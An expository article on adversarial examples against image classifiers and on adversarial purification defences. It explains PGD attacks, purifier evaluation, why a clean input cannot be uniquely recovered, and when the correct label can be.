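# Recovering clean inputs from adversarial examples: why the answer is not unique, and how purification relaxes the problem

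## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and purification

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts that people barely notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. Adversarial purification is a family of defences that try to undo the alteration before the model processes the input. The defender has only the altered input, which could have come from more than one original. Purification therefore has an easier goal than exact recovery, and whether achieving it is enough depends on what the defender wants to recover.

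Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found it hard to reconcile with how well the same networks classify ordinary test images. Most research since then has studied image classifiers, and the definitions below are for images.

### Classifiers, losses and attack budgets

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. Neural networks usually turn the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss,

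$$L(f(x), y) = -\log p_y(x),$$

where $y$ is the true label and $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to it. A classifier that puts 0.99 on the right class has a loss of about 0.01, and one that puts 0.01 on it has a loss of about 4.6. Computing this loss takes the true label. An attacker who starts from a correctly labelled photograph has that label, while the defender who receives the result does not, and much of the difficulty of purification comes from this asymmetry.

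Write $x$ for the clean input, the input as it was before the attacker changed it, and $\delta$ for the change. The adversarial example is $x_{\text{adv}} = x + \delta$, where

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon_{\text{adv}}, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d, \qquad \text{and } f \text{ gives } x + \delta \text{ a label other than } y.$$

The number $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the attack budget, the largest perturbation the attacker may add. The middle condition keeps the result a valid image, with each of its $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1. Some papers also require that the classifier was right about $x$. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that the definition assumes a change within the budget leaves the true class unchanged. This assumption fails for large budgets. An attacker who may move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a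 uniform grey square, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly.

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The norm ball around $x$ is the set of all inputs within a given distance of $x$. It is a cube under $\ell_\infty$ and a round ball under $\ell_2$.

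The most common test setting is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found it in nearly all the papers they re-examined. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Image files store these values as whole levels from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. An $\ell_2$ budget lets the attacker change some values much more than others. With a budget of 0.5, which Croce and colleagues also used, the attacker can shift all 3,072 values by a little over 2 levels each, or a single value by 127.

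Changes of this size matter because they add up across many input values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this for a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, the shift is about $96m$, although each value moves by only about 0.031. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same effect to appear, and their one-step attack based on this idea made a wide range of networks err.

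### How an attacker finds the perturbation

The attacker wants the point in the ball where the loss is highest. Trying every point is infeasible, because at 8/255 a typical colour value has 17 permitted levels and there are 3,072 such values. Attackers instead follow the gradient of the loss upward, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Despite its name, PGD increases the loss, by descending the negative of the loss. It runs as follows.

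1. Start at the clean input $x$, or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is the same calculation as in training, except that the network's parameters stay fixed and the pixels are what may change. The sign of each entry tells the attacker whether raising that value would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
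4. Project back into the ball: return any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ from its original to the nearest permitted value.
5. Clip to valid pixels, so that nothing falls below 0 or rises above 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In one line,

$$x^{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\Pi_{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\, \nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big),$$

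with $\Pi_{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}$ for the projection. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. Suppose a colour value starts at 100 and its gradient stays positive. It goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and there the projection holds it. A value that starts at 250 goes to 252 and 254 and then stops at 255, because the clip takes effect before the budget runs out. Under an $\ell_2$ budget the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation to the permitted length and keeps its direction. With a single step as large as the budget, PGD started from $x$ reduces to the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues.

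PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the ball. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses fell in a narrow band with no outliers. This is decent evidence that, for an ordinary network, other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses. The evidence applies poorly to networks with a purifier in front, because a purifier can make the gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples.

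### Changing the input instead of the model

A purifier takes the received input and returns a purified input, $x_{\text{pfy}}$, which then goes to the classifier. Many purifiers have their own limit, the purification budget $\varepsilon_{\text{pfy}}$, on how far $x_{\text{pfy}}$ may lie from the received input. Adversarial training, the main alternative, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Purification usually leaves the classifier unchanged and modifies each input when the classifier is used, which is why *TARO* (2026) describes it as an inference-time defence.

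A defender can put a purifier in front of a model already in service, and the purifier need not be tied to one kind of attack. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) presents this generality as the main advantage over adversarial training, which often works poorly against attacks unlike those in its training data. But the purifier also alters clean inputs, because the defender generally does not know which inputs an attacker has changed.

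Attempts to purify adversarial examples began soon after the examples were discovered. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014) trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and rebuild it, to map adversarial digits back to the originals. It also tried denoising autoencoders trained only on images with random noise added. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) trained autoencoders on clean images alone and combined them with detectors that reject inputs too unlike ordinary data. Later methods used generative models, which learn what clean images look like. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the word "purify" for a search for a more probable image close to the received one, and *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaced the received image with the closest one its generator could produce.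 *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021) lowered a self-supervised loss, which needs no label, instead of using a generative model of this kind. Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images step by step. The purifier adds noise to the received image and then runs the model to remove the noise.

### Measuring a defence, and what the attacker knows

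Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that the whole system, including the purifier, classifies correctly when nobody attacks, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack. The two can differ widely. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on images that AI agents take in, such as web-shop pages. Clean accuracy ranged from 81.5% to 91.5%, while robust accuracy against an attacker unaware of the defence ranged from 28.3% to 87.5%. Readers also need the accuracy of the static model, the underlying classifier without purification, under the same attack to tell what the purifier contributed.

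Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. The same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

An attacker with white-box access knows the model and all its parameters. For a purified system, Croce and colleagues take this to include the purification procedure and any auxiliary networks, but not the state of the random number generator if the purifier is random. Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption with the cryptographic principle that one should count on keeping secret only a small, replaceable piece of information, such as a key, and not the algorithm.

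An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence, typically by treating the purifier and classifier as a single network and running PGD through both. Gu and Rigazio tested their own defence with an adaptive attack in 2014. Their autoencoder removed most of the errors caused by the original attack, but the combined network was easier to attack than the classifier alone. For their convolutional network, the average distortion needed to cause an error fell from 0.095 to 0.038. An oblivious attack targets the classifier as if the purifier were not there. Such attacks have sometimes been called "white-box" too. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) objects to this usage because security against oblivious attackers is "far from sufficient to be interesting or useful in practice".

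### Three things that "recover" can mean

In papers on purification, "recovering the clean input" can refer to at least three goals. The first is to recover the original pixels, $x_{\text{pfy}} = x$, or something very near them, and Shi and colleagues begin from this version. The second is to find any input that receives the correct label, whatever its pixels. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) frames the goal this way. The third is to find any input that looks natural, meaning that it has high probability under a model of clean images. The clean input itself meets all three goals if the classifier labeled it correctly before the attack. An output that is merely close to $x$, or merely natural, may not meet the other goals.

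Shi and colleagues show a handwritten 8 that an attacker has perturbed so that the network classifies it as a 3. A purifier might return several kinds of image for it. A crisp 8 in someone else's handwriting would look natural and get the right label, but its pixels would differ from the original's. The original 8 with a trace of the perturbation left in might match the clean image almost everywhere and still be classified as a 3. A crisp 3 would look natural but be the wrong digit. An 8 covered in grey speckle might get the right label even though it looks unnatural.

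All of these have counterparts in experiments. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a denoiser to match the clean image pixel by pixel, and tested it on photographs that an attacker had perturbed by up to 16 levels. It cut the pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The small remaining perturbation grew as it passed through the classifier's layers, and near the output it was almost as large as it would have been without denoising. A simpler autoencoder, with more than twice the pixel error, reached 36.7%. When Liao and colleagues trained the same denoiser to match the classifier's outputs on the clean image instead of the pixels, accuracy rose to 69.2%, even though the denoised images were further from the originals than the adversarial ones were. The attacks were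 oblivious, so the results are weak evidence about security, but they are still good evidence that lower pixel error can come with lower accuracy.

The crisp 3 corresponds to what Nguyen and colleagues call purification error. They illustrate it with a toy distribution that has two peaks, one per class, at 1 and −1. They add noise to a point from the peak at 1, and the diffusion model moves the point to the peak at −1 as it removes the noise. The output is as probable as any clean point but belongs to the wrong class.

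Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that diffusion purifiers move adversarial images further from the clean originals in pixel space. On CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, a standard diffusion purifier raised the average $\ell_2$ distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance from 0.031 to 0.316, about ten times the attack budget. A measure of perceptual similarity also fell, so the effect is not limited to pixel norms. As a collection, the purified images resembled clean images more than the adversarial ones did, which is progress on the third goal. But across purifiers and settings, closer resemblance did not reliably go with higher robust accuracy.

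## Why one adversarial example can come from many clean inputs

Shi and colleagues state the goal of recovering the original pixels but soon abandon it. They write that the problem is underdetermined because different clean inputs can share the same adversarial counterpart, so there may be several or even infinitely many solutions. *Enhanced Countering Adversarial Attacks via Input Denoising and Feature Restoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) repeats the claim almost word for word. Neither paper gives a proof or example. The claim is correct, but how much it matters depends on how far apart the candidate clean inputs are and on what the defender knows about the attack.

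### The candidate set

Let $S$ be the set of all inputs that clean data can contain, known in statistics as the support of the data distribution. For CIFAR-10, $S$ would hold every 32 × 32 picture that someone could have taken of a cat, a ship or a member of the other eight classes. Suppose for now that the defender knows the attack budget. The candidate set is

$$C(x_{\text{adv}}) = \{\, x' \in S : \|x_{\text{adv}} - x'\| \le \varepsilon_{\text{adv}} \,\},$$

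the part of $S$ that lies in the norm ball around the received input. The attacker worked in a ball around $x$, but distance is symmetric, so $x$ always lies in the ball around $x_{\text{adv}}$ too. The defender can be sure of exact recovery only if the set has a single member.

This makes purification an inverse problem, which means working back from a measurement to whatever produced it. *On the Existence of Optimal Set-Valued Decoders and Their Accuracy Bounds* (Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues, 2023) treats such problems in general. A measurement $y = F(x, e)$ depends on a signal $x$ and some noise $e$, and the "feasible set" of $y$ contains every signal that could have produced it under some permitted noise. If $F(x, e) = x + e$ and the permitted noise is the norm ball, the feasible set is the candidate set. The paper's applications are in fields such as medical imaging and astronomy,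 where nobody chooses the noise, but part of its theory assumes the worst possible noise and so also covers an attacker.

### Counting the candidates for one image

If an attacker can change each value in an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 levels in either direction (a budget of 8/255), a received value that isn't near 0 or 255 could have started at any of 17 levels. A received value of 0 could have started at any of nine, from 0 to 8. The image has 3,072 values, so up to $17^{3072}$ arrays, or about $10^{3780}$, could have produced the received image. Even if every received value were 0 or 255, there would be about $10^{2931}$.

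Hardly any of these arrays are photographs. One drawn at random looks like the received image with static added, and no camera would plausibly produce it. So $10^{3780}$ is a very loose upper limit on the size of the candidate set. The real count is unknown because nobody has a usable description of $S$.

The candidate set contains more than one clean input, though. Moving one value that the attacker changed in the clean photograph one level towards the received image gives another candidate. It is still within the budget, and it is as good a photograph as the first because camera noise alone causes differences of that size. The same is true for any other value the attacker changed. Recovering every pixel exactly is therefore practically impossible, but errors this small don't matter because no one needs a photograph correct to the last level. Non-uniqueness becomes a problem when the candidate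 set also contains clean inputs that are far apart.

### The half-distance bound

Suppose that (0.30, 0.50) and (0.34, 0.50) are both clean two-pixel images and the attack budget is 0.02. An attacker who starts from the first image can add 0.02 to its first pixel, and one who starts from the second image can subtract 0.02 from its first pixel. Both produce (0.32, 0.50). A purifier that receives this input and returns (0.30, 0.50) is right in the first case and off by 0.04 in the second. If it returns (0.32, 0.50), it is off by 0.02 in both.

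No rule does better on both cases. Let $\pi$ be any deterministic purifier, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two candidates for the same $x_{\text{adv}}$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|x_1 - x_2\| \le \|x_1 - \pi(x_{\text{adv}})\| + \|\pi(x_{\text{adv}}) - x_2\|.$$

The two terms on the right are the purifier's errors in the two cases. They add up to at least the distance between the candidates, so at least one error is half that distance or more.

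Both candidates lie within $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ of the received input, so they are at most $2\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ apart, and the unavoidable error is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$. A purifier that returns its input unchanged also has an error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$. When two candidates are at opposite ends of the ball, as in the two-pixel example, returning the input unchanged therefore minimizes the worst-case error.

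Pairs this far apart exist among real photographs, such as a photograph and a copy that is 16 levels brighter throughout. The version halfway between them is within 8 levels of both. If a classifier gets that version wrong, the version could be an adversarial example made from either photograph. Perturbations found by PGD are much less regular than a change in brightness, and for a typical PGD example the distance to the farthest other candidate is unknown.

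Gottschling and colleagues prove the general version. They define the kernel size as the largest distance between any two signals that can produce the same measurement. The smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve lies between half the kernel size and the full kernel size. The theorem holds for nearly any measure of distance, so switching from pixel differences to a perceptual measure changes the numbers but not the argument. The kernel size depends only on the signals, the noise and how they combine, so a larger purifier or more training data cannot reduce it.

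The theorem also shows that a best method is to return the centre of the smallest ball containing all the candidates. In the two-pixel example, this centre is (0.32, 0.50), which need not be a clean input. For photographs, it would tend to be a blend of several pictures. A purifier that minimises its worst pixel error may therefore return an unnatural image.

The average error can be much smaller than the worst-case error if the worst cases are rare. If the less likely of two candidates has probability $p$, the average error is at least $p\|x_1 - x_2\|$. With even odds in the two-pixel example, this bound is again 0.02. If (0.34, 0.50) is the true origin only once in a hundred times, the bound drops to 0.0004, and a purifier that always returns (0.30, 0.50) achieves it. Purifiers that use a prior over images rely on uneven odds like these. *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) gives lower and upper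 bounds on the average error. These bounds can be computed from a finite sample and also apply to random methods.

### Randomising the output

A purifier might instead pick one of the two clean inputs at random, with equal probability. It then returns the right one half the time, whichever was the origin. A deterministic purifier can recover one of them every time, but then it never recovers the other. The random purifier also always returns a clean input rather than a blend of the two.

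Choosing at random does not reduce the expected error. Averaging both sides of the triangle inequality gives the same bound as before, and the coin toss has an expected error of 0.02 in either case, the same as the midpoint. Its expected squared error is higher, at 0.0008 against 0.0004. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard and score a random method by its worst possible output, because in some applications a single false reconstruction does harm. By that measure the coin toss has an error of 0.04, against 0.02 for the midpoint.

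Iagaru and colleagues study hallucinations, which are realistic but false details, in reconstructed medical scans and satellite images. They show that the ambiguity of the reconstruction problem can cause hallucinations whatever model is used. They also prove that a method whose outputs are always realistic and consistent with the measurement cannot insert a false detail larger than the kernel size. For purification, this means that a purifier that always returns a member of the candidate set stays within $2\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ of the clean input.

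Diffusion purifiers do not meet that condition. The average $\ell_\infty$ distance that Liu and Wei measured was about ten times the attack budget, so many outputs lie outside the candidate set. Liu and Wei were testing what they call the "clean image attraction" hypothesis. They trace it to the paper that introduced the diffusion purifier DiffPure, where the phrase "recovering clean images from the adversarial examples" appears.

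### What the defender does not know

The candidate set allows for every perturbation within the budget, but a real attacker runs a particular algorithm, and a defender who knew it could narrow the set. In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) write an attack as a function $\delta = \mathcal{A}(x, f, \varepsilon)$ of the clean input, the classifier and the budget. If the defender knows $\mathcal{A}$, $f$ and $\varepsilon$, a candidate $x'$ stays in the set only if running the attack on $x'$ produces $x_{\text{adv}}$.

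For the one-step attack, this test rules out nearly all candidates. The attack moves each value up or down by exactly the budget, unless the value's gradient is zero or the value reaches 0 or 255. That leaves two possible origins per value instead of 17, and about $10^{925}$ arrays instead of $10^{3780}$. The directions must also match the gradient at $x'$. The defender can check this for any one guess, but has no quick way to find a guess that passes.

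Knowing exactly how the attack algorithm works may not be enough to identify the clean input. Suppose the classifier in the two-pixel example ignores the second pixel and labels both clean inputs correctly, but makes errors when the first pixel is in a narrow range around 0.32. The loss rises towards this range from both sides, so a one-step attack with a budget of 0.02 moves both 0.30 and 0.34 to 0.32. PGD with a random start can turn each clean input into many different adversarial examples, which makes it more likely that two clean inputs share one.

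The defender also doesn't know whether an attack took place. A perturbation of zero is always within the budget, so the received input is itself a candidate whenever it looks natural. Someone who knew that an attack had succeeded could rule out the received input and every other candidate whose true label matches the classifier's output, but usually nobody knows this. Shi and colleagues point out that the attack budget is also unknown at test time, so the defender has to guess the radius of the ball. A radius that is too small may exclude the clean input, and one that is too large admits candidates that the attacker could not have started from.

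Denoising every input, including clean ones, can still raise overall accuracy. Gong and colleagues ran their denoiser on an equal mix of attacked images, images with random noise and clean images, and overall accuracy rose from 63.1% to 89.1%.

### Perturbations that are built to be reversed

Everything so far assumes that the perturbation is unknown. A defender who knew it could subtract it to recover the clean input. *Reversible Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2018) describes images designed to be reversed this way. They are meant for people who want automated systems to misread the photographs they post, but also want to recover the originals later.

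Their method uses reversible data hiding, which stores a message in an image's pixels so that a reader can extract the message and restore the image exactly. The sender makes an adversarial example, subtracts the original image to get the perturbation, and hides the perturbation in the adversarial example. The recipient extracts the perturbation, which also restores the adversarial example, and then subtracts it from the adversarial example to recover the original exactly.

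Embedding the hidden data changes the pixels again, which weakens the attack. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs and the classifier VGG-16, adversarial examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack caused errors 99.4% of the time before the data were embedded and 95.8% afterwards. For DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, the rate fell from 98.8% to 84.2%. For an iterative gradient attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 100, on a scale where pixel values run to 255, it fell from 48.5% to 28.4%. Larger perturbations are also harder to embed in the image. *Reversible Adversarial Attack based on Reversible Image Transformation* (2019) stores the original differently, and according to *Reversible Attack based on Local Visual Adversarial Perturbation* (2021), this approach avoids the limit on perturbation size.

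This is consistent with the half-distance bound because the received file contains a description of its perturbation, so only one clean input could have produced it under the agreed procedure. A hostile attacker has no reason to include such a description.

### Clean inputs and attacks with known structure

Exact recovery may also be possible without the attacker's help, if clean inputs and perturbations are different enough in kind. Two clean inputs lead to the same adversarial example when $x_1 + \delta_1 = x_2 + \delta_2$, which is the same as

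$$x_1 - x_2 = \delta_2 - \delta_1.$$

Recovery is unique if no two clean inputs differ by the same vector as two permitted perturbations. When any perturbation in a norm ball of radius $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is permitted, two perturbations can differ by any vector of length up to $2\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$, so clean inputs would all have to lie more than $2\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ apart. Recovery theorems avoid this requirement by restricting both the clean inputs and the perturbations.

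*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) lets the attacker change at most $t$ of the $n$ pixels, each by any amount (an $\ell_0$ budget). It also assumes that clean images are approximately sparse in frequency. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, and in many photographs a small number $k$ of these patterns account for most of the content, which JPEG compression also relies on. An image built from few waves is spread over many pixels, so it cannot closely resemble a change confined to a few.

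Their algorithm starts with empty estimates of the image and the corruption, and in each round updates both.

1. Subtract the estimated corruption from the received image, transform the result, and keep the $k$ largest coefficients as the new estimate of the image.
2. Subtract the previous estimate of the image from the received image, and keep the $t$ largest pixel values as the new estimate of the corruption.

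By the main theorem, the error in the top $k$ coefficients shrinks to the order of $\sqrt{kt/n}$ times the size of the remaining coefficients. If the clean image is exactly $k$-sparse, the remaining coefficients are zero and recovery is exact. For ordinary images, the theorem covers only the compressed version, and the fine detail outside the top $k$ is lost even if the attacker changes only one pixel.

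The theorem requires $t$ to be at most a small constant times $n/k$. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 784 pixels and $k = 40$, $n/k$ is about 20. Even for the most favourable transform, the inequality in the proof requires $3\sqrt{kt/n}$ to be at most 0.19, which puts $t$ below 0.1 on MNIST, so strictly speaking the guarantee does not cover even one changed pixel.

The algorithm works far beyond that. When an attack changed 30 pixels per digit, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 41.0%, and correction raised it to 86.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 24.8%, and correction raised it to 83.1%. The attacks were oblivious, so these results provide little evidence about security.

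Large photographs fit the assumptions less well because, as Bafna and colleagues note, images become less sparse in frequency as they grow. They also tested an adversarial patch, a disc about 80 pixels wide on a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, which covers more pixels than the algorithm can tolerate. They therefore searched for the patch's location instead of trying to recover the image. The patch had reduced top-1 accuracy from 76.4% to 12.0%, and this method raised it to 59.7%.

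Bafna and colleagues state that no algorithm can give a good solution to this separation problem under the $\ell_\infty$ budgets that most research uses. For example, a single faint wave across the whole picture can change every pixel by at most 8 levels and still be perfectly sparse in frequency, so the picture with the wave and the picture without it are both plausible clean inputs. However, Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, prove guarantees for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise using other algorithms. Given the wave example, these guarantees can only be that the result is near the clean signal, with an error that depends on the budget.

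Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering $\ell_p$ attacks*, seek exact separation under the usual budgets by assuming more about the attack. They build one dictionary from training images, grouped into blocks by class, and a second from the perturbations that $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks produce on those images, grouped by class and type of attack. They assume that a received image is a combination of images from one block of the first dictionary plus a combination of perturbations from one block of the second. An optimiser then looks for a combination that reproduces the received image with the smallest total coefficient size, summed block by block, which favours solutions that use few blocks.

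The structure of ReLU networks can explain why a new perturbation would be a combination of old ones. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear, apart from a constant, within each. Inside a region, every gradient of the loss lies in the same low-dimensional space, so the gradient at a test image can be a combination of gradients at training images, provided the region contains training images of the same class. This explanation fits the $\ell_2$ attack, which rescales the gradient, better than the $\ell_\infty$ attack, which keeps only the signs, because the signs of a combination of gradients are generally not a combination of their signs.

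The theorems show that the optimiser picks the correct blocks for every input exactly when the correct pair of blocks can always reproduce the input with a lower objective value than the wrong blocks can. This holds if the examples in the correct blocks cover their own space densely and the examples in all other blocks point in clearly different directions. The correct blocks identify the class and the type of attack. The clean image is also uniquely determined if the space of the class's images and the space of the perturbations share only the zero vector, because the received image then splits into an image and a perturbation in only one way.

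Thaker and colleagues concede that the assumption about images looks strong and that many datasets violate it. They chose the Extended Yale B set, which has 38 people's faces under varied lighting, as their main test because photographs of one face under different lights lie close to a low-dimensional space. Averaged over three kinds of PGD attack, the plain network was right 24.3% of the time. The class of the selected block was right 96.3% of the time, and the network was right 91% of the time when given the reconstructed face. Without the perturbation dictionary, the network's accuracy on reconstructed faces was only 2.3%, so modelling the attack was essential. But the method identified the type of attack correctly just 55.7% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The theorems guarantee the class and the attack type together, so their conditions evidently fail for many of these images,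 even though the dataset was chosen to suit them. On MNIST, where the images of a digit do not form a linear space, the class was right 82.8% of the time. These attacks were also oblivious.

CIFAR-10 photographs fit this model even less well. *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023) replaces the dictionary of images with the generator of a generative adversarial network, which turns a short code into a picture, and reports improved results on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. It proves that, under certain conditions, the optimisation converges to the best value of its objective. This does not make the answer unique, because two different pictures may fit the received image equally well. Recovering the clean image also requires a generator that can produce it.

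### Learning to estimate the perturbation

Gong and colleagues make no structural assumption and instead learn from examples. They used three known methods to attack five classifiers with ImageNet photographs, and trained a denoiser on 37,500 pairs of attacked and clean images. The denoiser estimates the clean image, and subtracting that estimate from the received image gives an estimate of the perturbation. They wanted the perturbation estimate for forensic reasons, such as finding which part of a picture the attacker had targeted.

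The comparison covers three training methods. The first minimises only pixel error. Denoised Smoothing, an existing method, also requires the classifier to respond to the denoised image as it does to the clean one. The proposed method adds the requirement that the estimated perturbation, when added to the true clean image, cause the same wrong answer as the real perturbation.

| Training | Distance to clean image | Denoised image gets the clean image's label | Estimated perturbation reproduces the attacked label |
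|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error only | 9.32 | 42.8% | 72.0% |
| Denoised Smoothing | 19.19 | 86.6% | 72.5% |
| Gong and colleagues | 13.04 | 85.7% | 80.4% |

The denoiser with the smallest pixel error restored the fewest labels, as Liao and colleagues had found with theirs. This may be partly because several clean images could have produced the same adversarial example. A network that minimises average absolute error does best by returning, for each pixel, the median of its values across these candidates, weighted by their probability. The result is a compromise between the candidates, which the classifier may not have learned to handle.

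The denoiser learns regularities of images and of the attacks in its training set. It restored the clean image's label in 94.6% of cases against AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that was absent from training. Against an adaptive attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 20/255, it restored the label in 36.3% of cases. An attacker who knows the denoiser can look for perturbations that lack the regularities it depends on.

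Gong and colleagues also tried to undo the attack directly by running PGD again from the adversarial example, this time towards the true class. They gave it the true label, the attacked classifier and the budget, information that no defender has. The attacked images were on average 20.6 away from the clean ones. With 20 steps and a budget of 20/255, the reversed attack restored the label 99.8% of the time but increased the average distance to 27.5. Their denoiser, which was not given the label, reduced the distance to 11.7 and restored 83.2% of the labels.

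## When the correct label can be recovered even though the input cannot

Gong and colleagues' reversed attack restored nearly every label while moving the images further from the originals, but it had to be given the true label. A defender without the label can sometimes still work it out. An adversarial example usually has many candidate clean inputs, and if they all belong to one class, the defender can be certain of the label without knowing which candidate is the original.

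The correct label can be recovered whenever clean inputs of different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ apart. Any two candidate clean inputs for the same $x_{\text{adv}}$ lie within $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ of it, so by the triangle inequality they are at most $2\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ apart and must share a label. That label is correct because the true clean input is one of the candidates. The argument holds for any attack algorithm and any classifier under attack.

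The defender does not even need to know the budget. The received input lies within $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ of its own class and more than $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ from every other class, so it is enough to return the class with the nearest clean input. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, use this rule to prove that a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists for such data. (They ask for a separation of at least twice the budget, which still allows a tie at an exact midpoint.)

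Suppose there are only three clean two-pixel images, with cats at (0.30, 0.50) and (0.34, 0.50) and a dog at (0.40, 0.50). The nearest cat and dog are 0.06 apart, which is more than the 0.04 that must be exceeded to guarantee the correct label with a budget of 0.02. A defender who receives (0.32, 0.50) cannot tell which cat it came from, but the dog is 0.08 away, outside the budget, so the original image was a cat.

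With a budget of 0.04, the classes would need to be more than 0.08 apart. An attacker can now turn either the second cat or the dog into (0.37, 0.50), and any deterministic rule gets one of the two cases wrong. The first cat is still safe, because it is 0.10 from the dog. So when the condition fails, it may fail for only some of the clean inputs.

Tramèr (2021) points out in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that error-correcting codes work on the same principle. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one bit, the received word is still closer to the one the sender chose. In general, if any two codewords differ in more than $2t$ places, the receiver can correct up to $t$ errors by picking the nearest codeword. Clean inputs correspond to codewords, and the attacker's perturbation corresponds to noise. Classification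 is easier than decoding in one way, because only inputs of different classes need to be far apart. But engineers can choose codewords that are far apart, whereas they can only measure the distance between photographs of cats and dogs.

### How far apart the classes are in real data

Yang and colleagues measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from every training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distances were all more than twice the usual perturbation budget.

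| Dataset | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The condition failed only for a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. In SVHN, removing three of 73,257 images was enough to satisfy it. On CIFAR-10, any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54 levels in some colour value, and the condition requires only a difference of more than 16. This is not very surprising, because the $\ell_\infty$ norm measures only the largest of 3,072 differences, and two unrelated photographs nearly always differ sharply somewhere.

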